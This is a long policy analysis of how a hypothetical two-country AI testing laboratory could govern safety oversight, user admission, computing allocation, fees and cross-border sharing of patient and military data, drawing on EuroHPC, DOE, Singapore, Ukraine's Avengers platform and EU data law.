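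Defenders of a single body reply that a separate safety board inside the laboratory, with the power to stop tests, is enough. This would be cheaper than a second institution, and the board would see problems sooner than an outside regulator. It would need much more power than an advisory committee, including the authority to stop a test at once without a vote of the governing board. Its members would also need their own budget, access to all logs and protection against dismissal by the laboratory's director.

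Neither European design, as its backers have described it, goes that far. CFG proposes two independent expert boards to keep a laboratory's work in line with its goals, but leaves ultimate control to the member countries. EFAI's advisory committee deals with management, research topics and computing time. Either design could include a stronger safety body later.

The reply is convincing for the conduct of tests. If the hospital agent starts to send real emails to real patients, somebody in the building must be able to switch it off, and a well-protected board can make sure of that. The board members from either country should be able to stop a test without the other country's consent, whatever share of the costs their country pays. An independent expert could then decide whether to restart the test, so that nobody could use this power to hold up a competitor indefinitely.

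The reply does not work as well for verdicts on products. A test can run without an accident and still show that the agent makes too many mistakes for use on a ward. Stopping tests does not correct an overly generous report on them. The laboratory could publish its measurements, with the method and the errors, and let a regulator with no stake in the laboratory's success decide whether the product is safe enough.

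## Which firms and researchers may use the laboratory

Admitting a user involves three decisions, which official announcements tend to treat as one. Eligibility covers which kinds of user may apply, for example any company registered in A or B. Authorisation covers which people and projects are approved, such as whether the operator lets a particular engineer log in or a particular agent run. Allocation covers how much machine time a project gets, and at what price. The hospital firm from B could be eligible because of its address, wait months for its engineer from D to be cleared, and then get too few hours to finish the test.

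If the founders keep the decisions separate, they have more ways to deal with an applicant that worries them. For example, they can refuse firms with owners from outside A and B, admit them after a closer check, or admit them at full price. With a single rule on who may "use the laboratory", they can only accept or refuse them.

Without published rules from a two-country laboratory, the best evidence comes from facilities that already admit outsiders.

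### Who may apply

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the supercomputer network that Canada joined in October, selects users mainly by location. Its founding regulation opens the machines to public and private users who live or are based in an EU member state or in a country associated with certain EU programmes. The governing board can admit others in "duly justified cases". For the older machines, EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* list Israel, Tunisia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom among the eligible countries, but not India or the Philippines. A Manila company admitted to the EU–Philippines AI Lab could not count on using those machines as well.

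The US Department of Energy (DOE) has "user facilities", large instruments and computers at its national laboratories that outside researchers can apply to use. The main distinction is between open and confidential research. Users pay nothing for non-proprietary work and the full cost for proprietary work, according to SLAC's *DOE Non-Proprietary User Agreement Required to Access National User Facilities* (2022). Non-proprietary users bring no secret data and may publish everything they produce.

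Paying for a proprietary project does not guarantee access to the Molecular Foundry, a nanoscience centre in California. The project still needs an approved, peer-reviewed proposal, according to Berkeley Lab's *User Agreements*. The contract is with the user's home institution, and both sides must sign it before work begins. Berkeley Lab reports that nearly all of the Foundry's projects are open rather than proprietary.

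Singapore selects by product. Its Global AI Assurance Sandbox pairs companies that have built or deployed a generative AI application with specialist testing firms. Two bodies run it: the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which is a government agency, and the AI Verify Foundation. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) sets four conditions for an application:

- It uses a large language model or a model that handles several kinds of data, with some exceptions for older image, video and voice systems.
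- It is in real use or about to be.
- The test concerns the application and not the underlying model.
- The test adds something to what the organisers already know.

None of these depends on where the company comes from. By May 2025 a pilot had matched 17 companies with 16 testers from around the world, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). Standard Chartered, a British bank, took part, according to IAPP's *Singapore offers potential blueprint for AI sandbox initiatives*.

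Singapore can be this open because it gives users very little. The organisers provide no test environment, so the work runs on the company's or the tester's computers, and the two negotiate their own commercial terms. A joint laboratory that hands out patient records and processors risks more if it chooses the wrong user. Even so, the hospital firm would probably find Singapore's conditions more sensible than a test of scientific excellence, because its agent writes discharge letters, which is useful but not very novel.

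The EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities have a purpose closer to that of a joint laboratory. They let companies try AI products under realistic conditions in health care, manufacturing, farming and cities, and they sell these trials, usually with discounts for smaller firms. The EU's AI factories, support centres built around EuroHPC's supercomputers, are supposed to use these facilities, according to *EU boosts European AI developers with the AI Factories call for proposals*. A health facility that already has hospitals under contract would be a better model for our invented laboratory than a supercomputer centre.

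### Firms with foreign owners

The operator can easily check a firm's address, but learns little from it about who controls the firm. Suppose the hospital firm is registered in B and employs 40 people there. A holding company owns 60% of it, and a fund in country E owns 60% of the holding company. The fund's economic interest in the firm is 60% of 60%, or 36%, so a rule that excludes only firms with majority foreign ownership might let it through. But the fund controls the firm, because it can outvote the holding company's other owners, and the holding company can outvote the firm's other owners.

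EU law now contains both kinds of test. The test in the 2021 regulation on EuroHPC is based on where the user is, while an amendment on "AI gigafactories", which are much larger computing centres, adds one based on control. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026), the organisation that leads a gigafactory consortium must have its headquarters in the EU and be controlled by people or organisations established there, "directly or indirectly, through ownership interest or via other means". That wording would cover the chain of holdings described above.

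The amendment, now in force as the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), also defines a "Cooperation Agreement" between EuroHPC and a third country, which is to settle user access for firms controlled by that country's people or companies. This implies that a Canadian-owned firm in Munich might need Canada to have such an agreement before it could use a gigafactory. Nobody has yet had to apply the rule to a user, because EuroHPC was still inviting bids to build the gigafactories in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

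A control test makes good sense for whoever runs the building but is more doubtful for users. Young technology firms often raise money abroad, so a strict test could exclude B's most promising companies. It would be better for the laboratory to admit any firm with real staff and activity in A or B, require it to disclose its owners, and deal with the risk from a particular owner when clearing the firm's project.

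A large US company's subsidiary with an office of 30 people in B would pass a location test, but it would not count as a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) under EU rules. These generally require fewer than 250 staff as well as limits on turnover or assets, and they count a parent company's figures. The subsidiary would therefore be eligible but should pay. If the parent also develops AI models, the subsidiary's staff should not see the secret test tasks. The laboratory could run the tasks itself and show the staff only the scores.

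It is harder to decide whether to admit a university spin-off with a defence customer. EuroHPC's machines are to "focus on civilian applications", a condition that covers how the machines are used but not the user's other business. Suppose a spin-off sells one version of an agent to hospitals and another to an army's medical service. It could test the hospital version on civilian records and then apply every lesson to the military one. Excluding all firms with a defence customer would shut out many makers of ordinary software. The laboratory could instead ask for a list of intended uses, test only the version it has approved, and let the body that supplied the records refuse a military purpose. Engineers could still use what they learned in military work, so a country that objects to any military benefit would have to exclude the firm.

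Spin-off founders also often still work for the university, which can determine who is responsible for a project and whether it counts as public research. A 2024 EuroHPC call required the lead researcher to have an employment contract with the applying organisation lasting at least three months beyond the end of the allocation (EuroHPC JU (2024)). This kind of rule gives the operator someone to hold responsible, but a founder on a university salary might have to apply through the university and then publish results that the company wants to keep confidential.

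Finally, a firm's owner can change in the middle of a project. Say the laboratory has granted a firm 120,000 hours of processor time and the firm has used 70,000 when a company from country E buys it. Cancelling the project would waste a test that is more than half finished, while ignoring the sale would make the original check pointless. The contract should require the firm to report a sale before it takes effect, or as soon as the law allows. The operator could then suspend access to records and secret tasks for, say, 30 days while it repeats the checks that depend on ownership. These checks need a deadline because a long delay could cause the takeover to fail. If the new owner fails the checks, the firm keeps the results it was already entitled to and the unused 50,000 hours go back into the pool.

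### Clearance for projects and people

The Genesis Mission, the US programme behind the billion-dollar partnership with Japan, has the most explicit recent conditions for outside collaborators. President Trump's order of 24 November 2025, in Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), foresees partners with advanced AI, data or computing capabilities, or with scientific expertise. The energy secretary must do four things to bring them in:

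1. Develop standard agreements for partnerships, including on the use of data and the sharing of models.
2. Set policies on who owns, licenses and sells inventions, including those that result from experiments directed by AI.
3. Apply uniform rules on data access and cyber security to non-federal collaborators, who must comply with classification, privacy and export-control law.
4. Establish procedures for the vetting and authorisation of everyone who seeks access.

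The order contains no nationality test, no vetting criteria and no deadline for the secretary to have the procedures ready. Its only provision on foreign partners is that the president's science adviser should identify opportunities for international collaboration "to the extent appropriate". The order creates no enforceable rights, so a refused applicant could not rely on it in court. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that it also cannot provide new funding or legal authority. The order is more useful as a list of what a joint laboratory needs than as a model for deciding who may use one.

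The DOE has a separate approval process for foreign nationals who want to visit its national laboratories or use their computers remotely. Reviewers look more closely at citizens of some countries. A user with a signed agreement and an excellent proposal can therefore still be unable to send a particular employee. Singapore focuses much of its checking on the testers, who must show technical expertise in designing and scaling tests. In 2026 it announced a programme to accredit them, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026).

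A joint laboratory has to decide how much a person's citizenship should count. The main argument for vetting by nationality is that the operator cannot investigate every engineer's private life, but governments know which states run campaigns to steal technology and which can legally compel their citizens to help. A passport is also quick to check, and applicants can predict the outcome. Some export licences depend on nationality, so the operator will have to record it anyway.

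The best objection to banning applicants by citizenship is that citizenship is a weak predictor of whether someone will steal from the laboratory. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1,000 people apply, 100 of them from a listed country, and that one in 100 of the listed group would steal something, ten times the rate among the others. A ban would exclude 99 harmless people to stop one thief, and would leave an average of 0.9 thieves among the 900 people admitted. The operator would still need passwords, logs and access limits for all of them, and with those in place the ban adds less. A higher rate in the listed group would strengthen the case for a ban, but a foreign intelligence service that knows about the list can recruit someone with another passport.

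Supporters of vetting by project focus on the harm a user could do. An engineer who queries a model over a network and receives scores on fictional patients can steal very little, whatever their citizenship. Someone with a copy of the model weights or real patient records could do much more damage. Supporters therefore think the laboratory should sort projects by risk level and concentrate its vetting on the riskiest.

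The main weakness of this approach is that it depends on knowing the risk in advance. Reviewers work from the applicant's description, and an applicant with bad intentions will describe something harmless. A project can also change. The hospital firm might begin with an agent that drafts letters and later connect it to the booking system. A person given an account for a minor project could also use the account to look for a way into the rest of the network.

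This weakness seems easier to fix than the one in nationality-based vetting. An operator can enforce a project's limits with technical controls and require a new review when the firm adds a tool or dataset, but it has no comparable way to make citizenship a better predictor. The laboratory should therefore start from the project's risk, carry out personal checks for the higher levels, and refuse people because of citizenship only where a law requires it or a government gives a specific reason. The engineer from D could then run the agent on invented records after an identity check, but would need fuller clearance to see real ones.

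The host country will probably insist on making the final decision about who enters the building, since its security services do the checks. The partner country should at least get a decision within a fixed time and a review by someone other than the official who made it. Otherwise the host could keep out staff from the partner's strongest firms without changing the eligibility rules.

### Machine time and waiting times

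Supercomputer centres measure allocations in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. EuroHPC offers companies three ways to get time for AI work, with figures from a 2025 presentation by EuroHPC JU (2025):

| Access mode | Size in GPU-hours | Length | Time to a decision | Basis of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 5,000 | 1–3 months | 2 working days | Technical feasibility |
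| Fast Lane | 10,000–50,000 | 1–3 months | 4 working days | Technical feasibility |
| Large Scale | 50,000–2,400,000 | 3, 6 or 12 months | 2 weeks after a cut-off date | Technical feasibility, innovation and impact |

The two smaller access modes involve no competition. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) describes a queue in which staff check applicants' eligibility and technical fit, then admit them in order of arrival. Large requests go to a panel of experts because one large request could use as much computing time as hundreds of small ones. For AI projects in science, peer review takes about a month and the allocation lasts a year, according to Pelegrin (2026). The biggest conventional computing projects wait six months for review.

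EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) also reserves up to 30% of the network's share of access time for industrial innovation and up to 25% for AI for science. Projects that have already won certain EU grants skip the evaluation and have priority. This avoids reviewing the same idea twice, but the grant panel may not have considered whether the project was a good use of scarce computing time.

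Testing usually needs much less computing than training. If the hospital firm runs its agent ten times on each of 10,000 records and each run takes three GPU-minutes, the total is 5,000 GPU-hours. That is exactly one Playground allocation, and eight GPUs could finish it in about 26 days. If clinicians then spend ten minutes on each of 3,000 letters, they need 500 hours, which is more than 12 weeks of full-time work for one doctor. A laboratory that allocates only GPU time could run out of doctors' time first, so it should ration both in the same way.

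EuroHPC's queue is a good model for small tests, because a company about to change its product cannot wait months for a panel, and a review could cost more than the computing. But the two- and four-day decisions cover only access to machines. The network does not decide that quickly whether a visitor may read hospital records, and a joint laboratory should not promise to do so.

### Fees and the limits on subsidies

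EuroHPC's AI access modes for industry are free for SMEs, including start-ups, while other industrial users can pay for commercial access, according to *Access calls for AI Factories* from the LUMI supercomputer centre in Finland. The regulation requires market prices for commercial use and limits it to 20% of the EU's time on each machine. Most users who get free time must share what they learn under open-science rules, but SMEs working on their own innovations are exempt.

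US Department of Energy (DOE) facilities charge companies of any size for confidentiality. The department's *Access to High Technology User Facilities at DOE National Laboratories* says that commercial users who pay the full cost keep their data and the rights to new inventions, with limited exceptions. Foreign companies may need extra approval for help with that cost. NERSC's *ALCC Proprietary User Agreement* (2016), a template from one of the department's computing centres, says the programme pays some or all of the cost for the US companies it selects, but a senior official must expressly decide to do the same for foreign ones.

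A testing laboratory should be careful about copying the American price difference, because the firms with bad scores would have the strongest reason to pay for secrecy. NERSC's *Proprietary User Agreement* (2016) partly addresses this problem by requiring even paying users to agree with the centre on a "meaningful list" of results for public release, and by making the title and scope of the work public. The joint laboratory could put the safety score on that list before the test starts and let the firm pay to protect its code. Singapore has chosen more secrecy. Participants publish a case study about their methods and difficulties, but the results stay with the company and its tester.

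Subsidy law limits how much free computing the laboratory can give companies. In the EU, free computing from a member state can count as state aid, which is a public advantage for selected companies that may distort competition. Rules from 2023 generally let a member state give a company up to €300,000 over three years without prior approval, counting linked companies together. The UK has a similar allowance of £315,000. At an invented market price of €2 per GPU-hour, the EU limit would cover 150,000 hours for a company that has received no other aid under it. A Fast Lane allocation of 50,000 hours would be worth €100,000, well below the limit. The largest allocation under Large Scale would be worth €4.8 million, so a member state would need another legal basis, such as the rules on research aid. Those rules often require the company to pay part of the cost.

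Money that EU bodies manage directly usually falls outside the state-aid rules, so EuroHPC's free hours do not prove that a member state could offer the same from its own budget. A two-country laboratory may have to track whose money paid for which hours, and the value of staff help and data counts too. The simplest scheme would be to give SMEs free small tests up to a fixed value and charge published prices above that value and to everyone else. The founders may also want to attach local conditions. In 2025, Singapore's organisers were working on partial funding for testing fees and planned to consider whether the test took place in Singapore. Each country in a joint laboratory might want tests to take place on its own territory, but a test in one building can meet that condition only for the host.

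### Dividing a million GPU-hours

Suppose the laboratory has 1,000,000 GPU-hours for its larger projects this year. Country A pays 60% of the cost and country B pays 40%. Each project needs 50,000 GPU-hours, so the laboratory can run 20. An expert panel ranks all applications, and 11 of the top 20 come from B, so B's users get 55% of the GPU-hours.

If merit alone decides, A's users get 450,000 hours and B's get 550,000. Under a strict return, each country's users get the hours their government paid for, which is 600,000 for A and 400,000 for B. The laboratory could also let B's share vary by up to ten percentage points on either side of 40%. Since merit would give B's users 55%, the operator would reduce their share to 50%.

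| Rule | A's users | B's users | Projects from B that lose their place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merit alone | 450,000 | 550,000 | None |
| Band of ten points | 500,000 | 500,000 | One |
| Strict return | 600,000 | 400,000 | Three |

The loss in quality depends on the scores of the projects near the cut-off. Suppose B's three weakest winners scored 74, 75 and 77 out of 100, and A's three best losers scored 73, 70 and 66. The band replaces the 74 with the 73, a loss of one point. A strict return also replaces the 75 with the 70 and the 77 with the 66, for a total loss of 17 points. The first exchange always loses the fewest points, because it swaps the weakest winner on one side for the strongest loser on the other. A band therefore avoids the worst exchanges and still moves some laboratory time to the country that paid for it.

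The argument for a strict return is political. If time is allocated on merit alone and valued at €2 an hour, A pays €1.2 million and its users get time worth €900,000, so A's taxpayers spend €300,000 on firms and universities in B. They may accept that once, but if it happens every year, A's parliament will ask why A doesn't buy its own computer. The band reduces the transfer to €200,000, and averaging shares over three years would let B have an unusually good year without a correction.

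The case for choosing projects on merit alone is stronger if the results benefit both countries equally, as when a test finds a dangerous fault in an agent that hospitals in A and B already use. But the panel then has to rank projects by that benefit. EuroHPC's experts score industrial projects for innovation and impact, and science projects for excellence as well. An ordinary product with millions of users could score poorly on innovation and still be the one most worth testing.

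EuroHPC gives the EU a share of time on each machine in proportion to what it paid, up to half for the largest machines, and the countries that host the machine get the rest. Each country's own funding agencies set the criteria for national access, according to Stoehr's *AIF User Journey*. Within the EU's share, the governing board monitors how much time each country's users receive. It may then adjust the time for categories of user or activity, or propose support for users who need more skills. Such support is worth copying, since A's applicants may rank lower for lack of practice at writing proposals.

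Any system that gives each country a share of laboratory use also needs a rule for deciding which country each user counts towards. The hospital firm with an owner in E would count towards B's share because it is registered in B, so B would use up part of its allocation on a company whose profits go largely abroad. A team with members from both countries could count half towards each. If it counted only towards the country of its lead researcher, applicants from B would look for a leader from A whenever B was close to its limit.

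## Rules for the shared data

The hospital firm needs patient records from country A, as well as computing time, to run its test. A laboratory can let foreign users benefit from its data in three ways. It can send them a copy. It can keep the data on its own machines and let users submit questions or programs and receive only the answers. Or it can let users train a model on the data and take the model home.

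Once the laboratory has sent out a copy of the data, it has little more than the recipient's promise about how the copy will be used. If it keeps the data and lets users query it, the laboratory stays in control, since it can log every request and cut off a user at any time. Training a model on the data can disclose records even if no file of them leaves the building, because the model's weights do leave and can contain parts of the records.

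### How a model can carry data out

Training mostly captures general patterns, but the weights can also store individual examples. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr, Wallace and colleagues prompted GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and recovered more than 600 passages of its training text word for word, some with people's names and contact details.

A dishonest user can also store data in the weights on purpose. Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017) did this in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* by altering the training program, and their models were still about as accurate as normal ones. A model with 7 billion weights of two bytes each fills 14 gigabytes, enough space to hold 10,000 patient records of 20 kilobytes each 70 times over. Nobody could find the records by reading through the file.

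Accidental leaks seem to be less common in very large training runs. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2024) tried to detect whether a given text had been in a model's original training data, and in most settings did barely better than guessing. But a visitor to a joint laboratory would more likely take a finished model and train it further on a few thousand local records, repeating each one several times, which makes the model more likely to store them. A ban on copying therefore leaves a large gap if it doesn't mention models.

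Testing alone doesn't change an agent's weights, so this problem arises only when the user also trains the agent. Many users will want to, because the obvious way to fix an agent that makes mistakes with A's patients is to train it on those patients' data.

### Ukraine's battlefield data and British firms

The most detailed public arrangement for this kind of sharing is a military one between the UK and Ukraine. On 24 August 2026, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy and Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed an AI partnership in Kyiv that gives the UK access to Avengers AI Labs, a platform where Ukraine's defence ministry lets companies train and test models for drones. The arrangement comes closer to the four conditions for a joint laboratory than the civilian ones do, but Ukraine alone owns and runs the platform. The two leaders signed only a letter of intent, according to Babel's *Ukraine and Britain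 will jointly develop military technologies based on AI*, so the binding conditions are probably in Ukrainian law and in the agreements with individual users.

The platform holds about 5 million labelled frames from the battlefield. Most come from DELTA, Ukraine's battle-management system, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms*, drones recorded the images and video with daylight and thermal sensors, and the set includes more than 6 million detections of objects. These objects include tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry, Shahed attack drones and reconnaissance drones. There can be more detections than frames because one frame can show several objects.

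Ukraine's ministry reports that a system trained on these data finds 70% of enemy targets in real time and processes over 100,000 drone video streams a month. The ministry does not give a false alarm rate. Without one, the 70% figure is weak evidence of quality, because a program that marked every object as a target would find every enemy target.

In return for the data, the UK offers Ukraine the support of British universities, researchers and technology companies. The UK government has not said how much this support is worth. It named three start-ups with pilot projects: Sintela from Bristol, Mind Foundry from Oxford and Skyral from London. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who confirmed that the three are working on two projects, but which firm works on which project is not public. One project combines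 Ukrainian data with British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors. The other explores low-power AI chips for drones and robots.

The cable project is about to start at a British defence site, where it is meant to detect hostile agents and protesters. The government mentions later use at airports, prisons and railways. Ukraine may not object, but these uses are far removed from the war in which its soldiers collected the data. A country that objects to such uses would need to list the permitted purposes before it gives access.

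A second stage began in September, when the UK Ministry of Defence invited proposals from companies for models that control swarms of drones. The subjects are target recognition, decisions shared among several machines, coordination with poor communications, and combining data from different sensors. The conditions made public for this stage are fairly specific:

- The British ministry selects up to 12 companies, whose proposals must meet both countries' defence requirements.
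- Ukraine completes its export-control procedures before a company gets access.
- Companies train and test their models inside a protected environment and cannot see the dataset directly or download it.
- Ukraine removes identifying details from the data and releases them with a delay, to avoid endangering its troops.

LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026) lists these conditions. Livingstone's *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (2026) confirms the ban on downloads and adds that Ukraine had shared combat data with allies before, so what is new is access to the platform.

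The legal basis is a Ukrainian government resolution of 12 March 2026. It prohibits direct access that would let a user extract, copy or transfer the data, according to *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, a summary by the Ukrainian law firm Asters. Each access agreement must define where and for how long the company may use the platform, whether it pays, how the ministry monitors it, whether it may hire subcontractors, and what happens after a breach or dispute. Ukrainian companies pay nothing. The ministry also checks that applicants are not under sanctions and have no owners or managers with ties to Russia.

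These rules stop the footage from leaving but not the trained models, which have to leave for the programme to serve its purpose. Three products built on the platform are already in use at the front, and the UK wants to make its new drone swarms in Britain. Under the resolution, AI models are among the military goods the project produces, and the ministry may export these goods with a permit from the state export-control service. That permit appears to be the main control on trained models. None of the public accounts mentions checking whether a model's weights contain stored footage.

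The omission is probably less serious here than it would be in a hospital. A program that marks tanks in a video produces boxes and labels, so it is difficult to recover the original images from it. The delay also makes old images less useful. But if Russia captured a drone, it could study which objects the model recognises, even if the model contained no footage.

Denmark followed on 18 November with a letter of intent between the two countries' defence ministers, who plan a joint working group, according to *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026) from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. The ministry and the Danish Centre for Artificial Intelligence in Defence signed a separate agreement on access to the platform, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine, Denmark sign strategic AI cooperation documents*. This division is sensible because the ministers can express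 their hopes in a political text while the institution that will use the data takes on enforceable duties.

### Personal data under EU law

Unlike pictures of tanks, hospital records are about patients who have legal rights over them. Suppose that country A is in the EU and country B is not. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable person. Records usually remain covered when names are replaced with codes, because the hospital can still match the codes to patients. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. Hospital records are unlikely to qualify for this exception, since a rare diagnosis and a few dates can be enough to identify a patient.

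The next step is to identify the controller, which decides why and how to process the data and has the main duties under the GDPR. Organisations that decide this together are joint controllers, even if one of them never sees any personal data. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), the Court held that a German training company shared responsibility with Facebook for data on visitors to the company's Facebook page, although the company received only anonymous statistics. The hospital firm would choose which patients to include and what to measure, so it would probably be a joint controller with the laboratory even if it received only scores.

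Joint controllers must agree on who does what, for example who answers patients' questions, and tell patients the essentials of the agreement. Patients can still exercise their rights against either controller. If both are responsible for harm from unlawful processing, a patient can claim all the damages from one, which must then recover the other's share.

The controllers also need a legal ground for using the records, and a second one because the records concern health. Explicit consent or national law on medical research can provide the second. The controllers need both grounds even if they have a permitted route for sending the data abroad.

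Only then does the question of transfer arise. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, uses three criteria in its guidelines on the subject. All of them must be met:

1. An organisation exports data while doing something to which the GDPR applies.
2. It sends the data to another organisation or makes them available in some other way.
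3. The other organisation is in a country outside the European Economic Area.

Remote viewing therefore counts as a transfer. If an engineer at the firm's office in B opens a record on a screen, the laboratory has made it available to an organisation in B, even though the file never left the server in A. A laboratory employee who travels to B and logs in from a hotel does not cause a transfer, because the data stay within one organisation. It is less clear whether a transfer occurs if the firm sends its engineer to A, and a careful laboratory would treat this as one too. The engineer's citizenship of D does not affect whether a transfer occurs, although it may matter under export-control law.

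There are three kinds of route for a transfer:

- **An adequacy decision.** The European Commission can decide that a country protects personal data well enough for transfers without further safeguards. The UK, Japan and South Korea have such decisions. Canada's mainly covers private companies, so it may not help a public hospital. India and the Philippines, which have two of the partnerships closest to a joint laboratory, do not have one.
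- **Safeguards between the parties.** The usual choice is a set of standard contract clauses from the Commission. Since the Court's *Schrems II* judgment in 2020, the exporter must also check whether the authorities in the other country could get at the data despite the contract, and add protection if so. Public bodies can use a legally binding agreement between themselves instead.
- **Exceptions for particular cases.** A patient can explicitly consent to a transfer after hearing about the risks, for instance. The Board interprets these exceptions narrowly, so they are unsuitable for the daily work of a laboratory.

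The option for public bodies is one of the few things a government agreement can provide that an ordinary contract cannot. A founding agreement could allow a public hospital in A to share records with a public institute in B on the same terms for every project. It would not cover the private firm, which would still need the standard clauses. It would be simpler to keep the records in A and give the firm only results that identify nobody, because then no personal data is transferred.

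The GDPR can apply to foreign patients as well. When a French institute analyses the records of patients in Delhi, it generally has to follow the GDPR because the institute is in France. It must also follow Indian law. Unlike the GDPR, India's data protection act of 2023 allows transfers to any country that the government has not restricted.

### The European Health Data Space

The EU also has a regulation specifically for health data, the European Health Data Space regulation, which came into force in March 2025. Its rules on research and other "secondary" uses list testing algorithms, including AI systems, as a permitted purpose, but most of these rules start only in March 2029. Until then, a laboratory will depend mostly on national law. Finland already has a comparable system, in which an authority called Findata grants permits and researchers work in approved environments.

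Under the European rules, a user applies to a national health data access body for a permit. The body normally has three months to decide, and can take three more. It provides anonymous data if they are sufficient for the purpose, and coded data otherwise. Patients can opt out. The user cannot use the data to advertise to patients or to make decisions against them, such as raising an insurance premium.

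A user with a permit works in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system that only named people can enter. Its operator must prevent unauthorised copying and keep logs of who did what. The user may download only non-personal data, and this condition seems to apply to trained models as well. In an opinion from December 2024, the European Data Protection Board wrote that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, directly or through prompts, is insignificant. A firm that wants to download its retrained model would have to show this, and the access body would need staff who can judge the evidence.

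Countries outside the EU can join the system's cross-border network only from the mid-2030s. A laboratory run by an EU country and a non-EU partner should therefore plan for the host country's access body to handle applications, including those for users from the partner country.

### American and Malaysian limits

American law generally restricts transfers less, but the US Department of Justice has limited some since April 2025. Its rule on bulk sensitive data covers health data on more than 10,000 people in the US over 12 months, and human genomic data on more than 100. As issued, the rule named China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela as countries of concern. It bans selling such data or access to them to people and companies linked to those countries. Some employment, supplier and investment agreements with those people and companies are allowed, but only under strict security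 conditions. The restrictions apply even to anonymised or encrypted data, whereas the GDPR does not cover truly anonymous data.

If A were the US, the rule could affect the hospital firm through its owners. The US rule counts ownership of 50% or more at each step, and the fund in country E owns 60% of the holding company, which owns 60% of the firm. If E were China, the holding company and the firm would both count as linked to China. Even if the firm had no such owner, a US supplier selling it access to the data would have to forbid it by contract from passing them on to a country of concern. A test on exactly 10,000 records would fall just below the threshold, but a second test for the same firm within the year could bring the total above it.

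Malaysia has taken a different approach with its planned government cloud for AI. The infrastructure and data will be in Malaysia, under Malaysian law and in the country's "possession, custody and control", according to The Business Times' *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development*. Malaysia will also decide on the cloud's design, purchases and operation. It has budgeted 2 billion ringgit (US$486 million) for the project. On 18 November 2026 the Malaysian and US leaders announced that they would cooperate on it. The US is offering US$50 million, and American companies may take part.

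The last phrase closely resembles one in the US CLOUD Act of 2018, under which US authorities can order a technology company within their jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data are abroad. Storing records in Kuala Lumpur would therefore not be enough to keep them from US authorities if an American company could read them. Malaysia would also have to hold the encryption keys and the administrator accounts itself. The agreements with companies that should settle this do not seem to exist yet.

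A joint laboratory could copy these terms, and a hospital in A would probably like them. But they give the host even more power over the partner, which already has to visit the host's building and use its machines. The partner should at least be able to inspect the access logs to check whether the host treats its users fairly.

### Five Safes and the checking of results

Lawful access can still be careless. Statistical offices and research data centres often use a test called the Five Safes, which Felix Ritchie developed at the UK's Office for National Statistics in the early 2000s. It covers the following points:

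- **Safe projects:** whether this is an appropriate use of the data.
- **Safe people:** whether the users have the training and honesty to follow the rules.
- **Safe settings:** whether the computer system prevents unauthorised use.
- **Safe data:** how likely it is that the data identify someone.
- **Safe outputs:** whether the results reveal anything about a person.

The five kinds of safety work together, so strict settings can compensate for detailed data. This is useful for testing medical agents, which need detailed records to produce realistic letters, but it is also a weakness. The test has no formula for how much of one kind of safety makes up for a lack of another, so two countries could apply it honestly and reach different answers.

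Safe outputs usually require a person to check each result before it leaves. A common rule is to withhold any number based on fewer than ten patients, but this can fail when someone compares two results. Suppose one table shows that the agent made 37 serious errors among 500 patients, and another shows 36 among the 499 who are under 100 years old. Both tables satisfy the rule, but anyone who subtracts one from the other learns that the agent made a serious error about the only patient aged 100 or over, whom the neighbours may well know. The checker therefore has to consider earlier releases, including those to other users.

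People can check a table in this way but not a model with billions of weights. GRAIMATTER, a British research project led by the University of Dundee, published guidelines for releasing such models in 2022. They recommend attacking a model before release to see what it reveals, and warn that some simple kinds of model contain actual training records by design. A failed attack is some evidence that a model doesn't reveal its training data, but someone else may later find an attack that works. The laboratory should therefore keep sensitive models inside unless there is a good reason to release them.

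### Sending the test to the data

In federated analysis, several institutions each keep their own data. The user sends them all the same program and combines the results they return. In a joint laboratory, hospitals in A and B could both test the agent this way without giving each other their records.

OpenSAFELY, a British research platform, shows that researchers can analyse patient records without seeing them. They write their programs using invented data, and the platform runs the programs on the real records where they are already stored. In *Factors associated with COVID-19-related death using OpenSAFELY* (2020), Williamson, Walker, Bhaskaran and colleagues used it to study more than 17 million adults in England. The platform also publishes a log of the programs, so outsiders can see what researchers did with the data.

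Testing medical AI across institutions has worked too. In *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, Zenk, Baid, Pati and colleagues (2025) had 32 institutions run programs that mark brain tumours on scans. The programs did well on average but failed on some institutions' data. A test at one hospital could have missed this kind of weakness, which a joint laboratory should find.

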